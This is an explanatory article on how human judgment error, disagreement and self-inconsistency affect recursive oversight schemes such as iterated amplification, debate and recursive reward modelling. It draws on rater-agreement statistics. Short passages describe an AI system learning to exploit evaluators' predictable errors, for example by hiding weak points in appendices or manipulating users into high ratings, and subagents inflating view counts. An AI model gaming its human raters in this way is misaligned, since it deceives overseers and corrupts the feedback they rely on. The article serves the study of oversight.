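# Human judgment error and inconsistency in recursive oversight

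## Where do human judgments enter recursive oversight, and what counts as an error?

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too large or difficult for one person to check. A person, or a model trained on people's judgments, splits the task into smaller questions, splits those again where necessary, and judges only manageable pieces. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the three best-known versions in 2018: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.

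All three address a shortage of training signal. A machine-learning system learns from a signal such as a label, a score or a demonstration. In Go the rules supply the score, and in image recognition a person supplies the label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes other tasks, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, as "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can perform them or take in enough of the material to judge how well a machine did.

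### Iterated amplification

Suppose a city has a hundred-page design for a tram line and wants to know the largest risks of building it. An expert may not have time to read the whole document, but can read parts and ask for help with the rest. One round of iterated amplification then goes as follows.

1. A human expert, H, writes a subquestion that would help with the main one, for instance whether the construction costs are in line with comparable projects.
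2. A copy of the current assistant model, X, answers it. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion (how often will the trams be out of service?), and continues for a fixed number of turns.
3. H combines the answers into a verdict on the design. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this composite of one human and several copies of X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers until it can give directly the sort of answer that the slower composite gives. This step is distillation.
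5. The improved X becomes the assistant, and the cycle repeats.

At the start X answers at random, so H has to rely on unaided reading. H can still answer some small questions, such as whether the budget table includes a contingency, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to manage slightly larger questions, X learns those too, and the range of questions X can answer grows. If all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. It doesn't need to work through the amplification tree (the tree of questions and subquestions) when it answers, because the tree is used only to generate training data.

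The human, H, makes three judgments in this process: which subquestions to ask, how to answer a small question, and how to weigh the answers that come back. Each can fail separately. H may never ask about the soil survey, may misread a table, or may weigh five sound answers badly. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict H's subquestions and final answers. H′ then generates X's training data, so H's errors can also reach X through H′.

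Their experiments used a hand-coded algorithm instead of people to decompose the tasks. On five algorithmic tasks, such as applying a permutation up to 64 times or finding the distance between two points in a network, the method learned nearly as fast as ordinary supervised learning from the true answers, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-coded algorithm. The results are evidence that the training loop can be stable when the decompositions are sound. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether humans can decompose real tasks.

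### HCH, debate and recursive reward modelling

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's name for the ideal that amplification approaches. A person who receives the tram question may consult copies of the same person, who may consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model trained to imitate the amplified system would reach HCH only with unlimited data, model size and training time. HCH contains no machine-learning error, so any fault in it comes from the human or from how the humans divide the work. According to Hubinger, HCH's safety depends heavily on which humans it includes and what policy they follow.

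*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. For example, one agent might name flooding at the depot as the main risk, the other might reply that the drainage plan covers it, and the first might then point out that the plan relies on a pump missing from the budget. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments and gives one verdict at the end. The method depends on that verdict and on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper treats whether this hypothesis holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

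In reward modelling, a reward model learns from a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose a recursive version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which agents trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent. For example, an agent that checks costings could help a user score one that drafts whole tram designs. The scheme assumes that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

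### The inductive argument and its base case

The argument for trusting such systems resembles a proof by induction. Ajeya Cotra set out its conditions in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 summary of Christiano's proposal. The argument assumes that the human overseer has the right aims and that the first assistant, A₀, learns to act as the human would. If assistant Aₙ is aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what the human wants, then a human working with many copies of Aₙ should form an aligned team. If the team is aligned, then a model Aₙ₊₁ that learns by narrow imitation to reproduce the team's results should be aligned too. If both steps hold every time, every later assistant is aligned, however capable it becomes. Neither step has been proved. Cotra describes amplification and distillation as placeholders for procedures that nobody has yet fully specified, and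 she says her conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient.

The base case is an ordinary human judging a small question. In the first round of amplification, the assistant is useless, so H can ignore it and the model learns from H alone. The same holds at the leaves of the tree, where somebody reads one table and reports what is in it. The other two schemes also rely on human judgment. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that the first agent in recursive reward modelling learns from human feedback alone, and a debate runs until it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly.

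For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant items, including factual claims, records of AI agents at work and possible cases of deception. Committees of three unassisted raters, deciding by plurality, were right on 62.5% of the items. Human verdicts therefore can't be treated as ground truth, but this figure is not an estimate of human error at the leaves of an oversight tree, because the researchers chose datasets that models found hard and many of the items are long transcripts.

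The same study is relevant to higher nodes, where a person works with an assistant's answers. In one condition, Google's Gemini model split each item into subtasks, pre-filled the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the rater. Committees in this condition were slightly more accurate overall than unassisted committees, at 64.5%. But on the items that Gemini had got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8%, against 36.2% for unassisted ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. The results suggest, though, that a person's error rate at a node cannot be treated as fixed, since it may depend on the answers that assistants below pass up.

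### Bias and noise

Irving and colleagues replace the human in their theoretical results with a function that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false, so the same question always gets the same answer. A more realistic human oracle maps each question to a probability distribution over answers. H(a | q) is the probability that question q receives answer a, given that the answer can vary with who is asked and when.

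An error is then a departure from some standard. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal study of debate, defines debate error as the deviation between a debate's outcome and the true answer, and the same definition works for a single judge when a true answer exists. Suppose the question is by what percentage the tram line will exceed its budget. Let t be the true figure, Y the judge's answer, and μ the average of Y over judges and occasions. Then

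E[(Y − t)²] = (μ − t)² + Var(Y)

or, in words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. To see why, split the error Y − t into (Y − μ) and (μ − t) and square the sum; the cross term vanishes because Y − μ averages to zero. If the true overrun is 30%, the average answer is 20% and the answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean squared error is 100 + 225 = 325. Averaging many independent answers would shrink the 225 towards zero and leave the 100 untouched.

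The identity also covers yes-or-no questions. If "yes" is scored as 1 and "no" as 0, the true answer is yes, and the human says yes with probability p, then the mean squared error is 1 − p. This is the sum of a bias term, (1 − p)², and a variance term, p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of the error. At p = 0.4 they are 0.36 and 0.24, and the human is wrong more often than right. Whether p is above or below one half matters a great deal when several judges vote.

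Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide the variance according to where it arises. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages: one assessor rates every design as riskier than a colleague does. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when one assessor is strict about costs and relaxed about safety and another is the reverse, though their averages match. Occasion noise is the variation within one person, who may pass a page on Monday and query it on Friday. The book counts occasion noise as the transient part of pattern noise. Kept separate, the components give

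answer = truth + shared bias + level + stable pattern + occasion

and if the last three are uncorrelated, their variances add up to Var(Y).

In an amplification tree, which kinds of error count as noise depends on who fills the nodes. HCH fills every node with the same person. If that person is harsh, every node is harsh, so what would be level noise across a population becomes a bias of the whole tree. The person's stable pattern becomes a bias in the same way, and only occasion noise still varies from node to node. In a tree staffed by different people, all three remain noise. A distilled model that always gives the same answer to the same question has no occasion noise left, and any error it has learned on that question recurs each time.

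### When disagreement is not error

Two competent engineers may name different risks as the largest in the tram design, such as flooding and a shortage of trained drivers, and both answers may be acceptable. For questions like this, the standard is a set of acceptable answers, and the error rate is the probability that H gives an answer outside the set. Agreement between judges doesn't measure this error rate. Two judges who choose independently and with equal probability among four acceptable answers will agree only a quarter of the time, though neither makes an error, while judges who share a misconception can agree every time on a wrong answer.

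How much error a disagreement rate implies therefore depends on the type of question. If a question has exactly one right answer, at least one of two judges who disagree must be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 30% implies an average error rate of at least 15%. The same rate implies nothing about error when several answers are acceptable, because judges who disagree may both be right.

Questions of value are harder because there may be no outside standard. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and in their scheme what makes an answer good is only implicit in how the human combines the subanswers. One could instead compare a hasty verdict with what the same person would conclude with more time and help. Some readings of HCH treat the whole tree as a definition of that considered judgment, but then the human's mistakes inside the tree become part of the standard, and it is unclear what would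 count as an error.

### Failures of accuracy and failures of intent

The inductive argument is about alignment, not accuracy. Christiano's post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges, because it believes the operator likes apples, is aligned but mistaken. So is an assistant that sincerely checks the tram budget but misreads a column. Cotra's conditions for the two inductive steps likewise exclude "misaligned optimization" but do not mention wrong answers.

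Christiano's early posts are mostly about intent and deliberately set aside much of the accuracy problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, considers whether an assistant's many subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe. It replies that people's mistakes might do so too, and that the aim is only an assistant that does not *try* to cause one. The FAQ also concedes that when each assistant delegates to the next, the one a hundred layers down will by default have a badly distorted idea of what the operator cares about. Christiano's remedy is to preserve a stronger property than alignment at each step of delegation. He calls it corrigibility, which means alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned. A corrigible assistant asks when unsure. The FAQ says the case for this approach rests on intuitions, and even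 if they are right, the question eventually goes back to a person who may answer it wrongly.

The two kinds of failure also mix in large systems. In an example from the FAQ, the operator wants more revenue for YouTube, one group of assistants proposes more views as a subgoal, and a second group competently pursues that subgoal by counting every view three times. No assistant has bad intentions, but the second group does not understand how views relate to revenue, so the system as a whole optimises for the wrong thing.

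### What can happen to an error

An error at one node may average out before it reaches the root, but only if the errors have no common direction and some step pools many judgments. Distillation may be such a step. Irving and colleagues remark that supervised learning can improve on its training data only by removing "unsystematic errors".

Error may compound instead. If a verdict on the tram line requires five correct subanswers, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found a mild version of this in their algorithmic experiments. The amplified system's accuracy on problems one level deeper was slightly lower than X's accuracy on the level below, because the amplified system needed several correct answers from X at once.

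A system in training may also learn to exploit human error. An agent rewarded for a human's approval gains from whatever the human overrates, and Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent trained to maximise reported satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Predictable errors are the easiest to exploit. If assessors regularly skip the appendices, a system that drafts tram designs can earn better scores by putting the weak points there, and it can learn to do this without any concept of deception.

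## How often do different people judge the same answer differently?

Researchers who collect human judgments seldom know the correct answers, so instead of counting errors they usually measure the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. When two people choose the better of two AI answers, they typically agree 60% to 80% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. Experts with more time do not clearly agree more often.

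### Choosing between two AI answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labelers read a post and chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model was trained on their choices. In a training round, the researchers showed the labelers which summary they preferred on some items and why. The researchers also dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons in the reward model's training data, and with researchers on about 73%, with a standard error of 3 points. Both rates exclude comparisons where a judge had no preference.

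The researchers did not agree with each other much more often, even though they had written the instructions. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a baseline model's summary with a human-written one. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, or one may simply have persuaded the other, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

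*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63%, for agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the crowdworkers who compared its assistant's replies. Anthropic selected these workers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement with others, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. OpenAI screened the roughly 40 contractors who worked on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening and instruction probably explain some of the gap between the two companies, but the tasks differed too.

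Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the original disagreement was probably about how much safety should count against helpfulness. This is mildly encouraging for recursive oversight, which relies on narrow questions, but somebody still has to weigh the two answers, and the disagreement about the trade-off moves to that step.

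### Expert judges

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations compare work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, some made by AI systems and some by human experts. The average comparison took over an hour. On 208 tasks, after excluding 12 that an automated grader could not handle, the professionals' agreement was 70.8%, slightly below the summary labelers'. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because GDPval gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other has a preference.

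In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. Agreement on the summaries also fell as the two candidates became closer in quality. This is a problem for oversight because better AI systems produce more of these close comparisons.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read an AI's reply to a health question and decided whether it met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. They disagreed most often on replies of middling quality and rarely on clearly good ones. The paper cites a similar result from pathology, where concordance on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall but 48% for atypia, a borderline diagnosis.

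Very little of this disagreement comes from some physicians grading more harshly than others. Stable differences in physicians' average leniency (level noise) explain only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explains another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise. That attribution is too strong. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad replies. As a rough correction, if two verdicts on the same case, scored 0 or 1, differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within a case is half of that, about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement between judges would then account for around 60% of the variance, far more than leniency explains.

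In 2014 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, divided its reviewers at random into two committees and had both review the same 170 of its 1,678 submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the rate was 23.0%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they agreed on many rejections, which kept these rates low. In each year, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). If the 2021 conference had taken only the papers marked for its two top categories, the committees would have accepted 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers, with 3 in common.

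Individual reviewers agree less than those committee decisions might suggest. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between human reviewers' scores at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, over 112,180 pairs of scores given before the authors replied. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two sets of reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They treat this as a lower bound on agreement, because different people reviewed the two papers in each pair, and one harsh reviewer can reverse the order.

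Reviewers also notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared the separate criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and found that one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had raised about the same paper. So two competent people might build quite different amplification trees for the same tram design, even if they would answer every subquestion the same way.

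### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who pass almost everything will agree often, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each judge kept to their usual proportion of verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose two engineers each check the same 100 pages of the tram design and either pass or query each page.

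| Usual verdicts | Both pass | Both query | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes half the pages | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Each passes nine pages in ten | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

Agreement is 80% in both rows, but in the second row the engineers never query the same page. That agreement is no use if the check is meant to find faulty pages.

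The same correction for chance makes the experts' agreement look weaker. HealthBench physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). They actually agreed 77.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees accepting papers at random at the actual rate of 22.7% would have disagreed on 35% of them. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a kappa of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression in the DSM-5 field trials.

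Agreement among crowdworkers can fall in the same range. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies from AI assistants. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32 on α, another measure that corrects for chance agreement.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so the same judges can have a different kappa on two batches of material even if their skill doesn't change. Neither kappa nor the raw agreement rate can detect a misconception that the judges share.

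### From agreement to an error rate

Getting from agreement to error requires assumptions. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and two judges who each err with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Rearranging gives 2e² − 2e + (1 − a) = 0, and the quadratic formula gives two solutions, which add up to 1. If the judges do better than a coin, the smaller is the right one:

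e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Source | Judgment | Agreement | Implied error per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, researchers on the easiest pairs | 80% | 11% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, labelers with researchers | 73% | 16% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, researchers on the hardest pairs | 65% | 23% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medical replies against a criterion | 77.5% | 13% |
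| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work (rough, because of ties) | 70.8% | 18% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Replies from an assistant | 63% | 24.5% |

The 73% figure has a standard error of 3 points, which gives a range of about 14% to 18% for the error. The table omits the 95% that researchers reached after discussion because their verdicts were no longer independent.

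The formula also assumes that both judges are equally accurate. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the general relation is 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). An agreement rate of 63% between researchers and crowdworkers could mean that both err 24.5% of the time, or that the researchers are always right and the crowdworkers err 37% of the time. The right reading depends on whether the researchers' opinion is treated as the standard or as fallible. Treating it as fallible can give odd results. On one subset of summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Taken literally, these figures imply that the labelers were more accurate (10% error) than the researchers who trained them (16%), although the difference is within sampling error.

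Shared errors distort the conversion from agreement rate to error rate the most, because they count as agreement. If 90% of people are misled by a chart, two people chosen at random will agree about it 82% of the time, and the formula will give an error rate of 10%. Errors are also correlated across a set of questions when some questions are harder than others for everybody, even if judges err independently on each one. Suppose judges err on 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and the set has equal numbers of each. Their true average error rate is 25%, but their overall agreement is 70.5%, for which the formula gives an error rate of only 18%.

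Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, and Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Two workers who both skip the check will agree, and both will be wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the historical example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through the aether, an invisible medium that does not exist. They argue that much research on AI safety involves tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and that human researchers share biases. On such tasks, a high agreement rate would be poor evidence of accuracy.

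Legitimate differences between judges, by contrast, inflate the estimated error rate. Suppose 40% of comparisons are matters of taste that divide people evenly, and each judge errs 5% of the time on the other 60%. Judges would then agree about 74% of the time, and the formula would give an error rate of 15%, three times the true rate on the questions that have a right answer. An observed agreement of 73% could therefore come from careful judges with different tastes or from careless judges who make the same mistakes. The implied 16% error rate is a useful reference point if one accepts the formula's assumptions, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

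### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers of reward models have mostly treated disagreement as noise. A common procedure trains the model to predict the majority choice among several annotators (people who label data), so a dissenting vote counts as a mistake. This makes sense when a question has a right answer and the mistakes are scattered. However, when Stiennon and colleagues excluded workers whose agreement was poor, their reward model did not improve. Workers' low-confidence labels were also worth keeping.

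Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement is not error. They studied MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of AI responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators each. After setting aside cases where everybody was indifferent or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A version of kappa that penalises larger differences more heavily was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

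They then read samples of these split cases and classified the causes, allowing more than one per case. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting appeared in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous requests, where both responses followed a reasonable interpretation, in 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other defects in a response, which one annotator may have missed or taken less seriously, appeared in only 14% and 24%. Neither choice seems like a mistake in one example, where the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one.

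This classification is less certain than its percentages make it seem, because it rests on the researchers' own reading of the examples. When two responses differ in length, a careless click looks the same as a difference of taste. The three researchers who classified the examples agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. But the main practical finding doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Standard reward models strongly favored one response when annotators were split, much as they did when annotators agreed. They still did so when trained on every individual vote instead of the majority vote.

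*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the material, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation. A model can learn only systematic variation, such as some annotators' consistent preference for short answers, because random clicks have no pattern.

In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed more often when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but hardly more often when the medicine itself was uncertain. A separate panel process had marked which cases had each kind of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only genuine medical uncertainty, and 28.0% of those with missing information or unclear wording. Better questions might therefore remove some disagreement without overruling a minority, but the gain would be limited because these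 categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that both sides assume too much. In their view, some annotations express no preference at all. For example, people asked to rate a routine greeting will pick a number because they have to enter one. Other annotations record constructed preferences, which people form on the spot and may change when they see the question again. In other cases, annotators have stable views but are answering different questions, since "helpful" can mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. Preserving every vote as a sincere value would also preserve the meaningless ones, and a majority vote cannot fix a question that people read in different ways. They accept that disagreement is mainly random error when judges understand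 the criterion alike, have stable views and face a task that does not distort their answers.

Those conditions are easier to meet at some nodes of an amplification tree than at others. If judges split on whether a budget table includes a contingency, someone has misread the table, and it makes sense to find out who. But when they disagree about which risk is largest, a majority vote can discard a reasonable view along with the errors. In HCH, where one person fills every node, this kind of disagreement would disappear from the data, and nobody inside the tree could object to that person's values.

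## How often does one person contradict their own earlier judgment?

Two people may disagree about an AI's answer because they want different things, but when one person gives two different verdicts on the same answer, the reason can't be a difference in values unless that person's values have changed in the meantime. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Few researchers have measured it for AI answers. In one small study, ten people compared pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply 68% of the time, which is no better than the agreement between different labelers in some of the studies above. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this kind of instability since the 1960s and found that some of it is not random.

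### Preferences that form when someone asks

The political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same American adults the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Answers were more stable on questions about a visible group of people, and least stable on questions about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than opinion on any policy.

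Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and gave non-attitudes, answers offered only because an interviewer had asked. Suppose, for example, that a share s of people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers by tossing a coin. The share who pick the same side both times is then s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 65%, 30% of people hold a fixed view.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a later analysis of the same interviews, rejects the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans hold true attitudes. It argues that a person can have an attitude and still answer differently from one interview to the next. In a simple version, each person leans one way and answers against their own leaning with probability e. The formula for two judges in the previous section then applies to one person on two occasions, and 65% agreement gives an e of about 23%. Both accounts fit the figure,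 but the difference matters for oversight. Asking several times and taking the majority answer will usually recover a real leaning, but it can't help if the person is answering at random.

People can also contradict themselves because the form of the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

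In 42.5% of cases, students chose the safer of two bets but then asked a higher price for the riskier one, which is inconsistent because people should ask more for the bet they prefer. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1% of cases. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference, and students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

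The gap was smaller when another group named the most they would pay for a bet (27.1% against 12.7%). It remained large when 14 students played for real money, were reminded of their earlier answers and could revise them (32.1% against 4.8%). Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

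Framing effects are another example of preferences being constructed on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently after reading about a "90% survival rate" than after reading about a "10% mortality rate". Framing experiments often give the two wordings to different groups, which can show that wording moved the average but not how many individuals would contradict themselves. To measure that, researchers have to show both wordings to the same person.

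### Repeated and reworded items in AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for such contradictions. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

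In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. This is not a retest rate, because people may reasonably score different replies differently, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same reply. Only 44 of those 65 also came from the same model. In a robustness check in the same paper, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. That rate is nearly the same whether the prompts must be identical or only loosely similar, which suggests that many of these pairs are also different replies to one prompt.

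The 44 exact repeats are better evidence that people contradict themselves. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. The remaining case was a genuine but unsettled view.

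These shares don't measure how common each problem is, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers counted a contradiction as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges fell into that category.

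PluriHarms has a headline inconsistency rate of 35.7% (240 of 673 observations), but this includes four pairs of requests that deserved different ratings. In one of these pairs, one request was about how a school records grades and the other was about pupils' personal details more broadly. The researchers judged three further pairs equivalent. On those three, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

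| Subject of the equivalent requests | Average harm, wording A | Average harm, wording B | Raters who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their ratings by over 30 points on the software requests, but the averages were almost the same because the increases and decreases cancelled out. On the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points. Some of that fall may be a legitimate response to differences between the requests. One was about raising reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other was about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged them equivalent, but a rater could reasonably think one sounds more like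 sabotage.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is linked to lower harm ratings. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. People with higher ratios rated content as less harmful on average (r = −0.65), and the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half.

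The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half voted. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% seems to combine both counts. Filtering out the less consistent half alone would have changed about 11% of verdicts.

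This measure of inconsistency compares ratings of different requests on the same theme, whereas a retest compares repeated ratings of the same request. Someone who considers most privacy questions harmless and a few very dangerous may therefore get a high ratio for drawing sensible distinctions. Without a retest, we can't tell whether the lenient raters were inconsistent or were responding to real differences between the requests.

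Random answers could also produce this pattern. Someone whose ratings are spread evenly at random between 0 and 100 will average 50 whether the content deserves 5 or 95, and so will look lenient about dangerous requests without holding lenient views. If this is the explanation, the same people should look too strict about harmless requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues' overall averages can't show whether they do.

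Developers probably can't avoid inconsistency by choosing different raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, and the raters did not divide neatly into reliable and unreliable groups.

### Asking the same person again

The three-day retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when chatbots should use personal information about a user. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair used such information. In the retest, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

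| Original preference | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is very small. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may be moves to a tie rather than reversals. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their models and kept only the strong ones.

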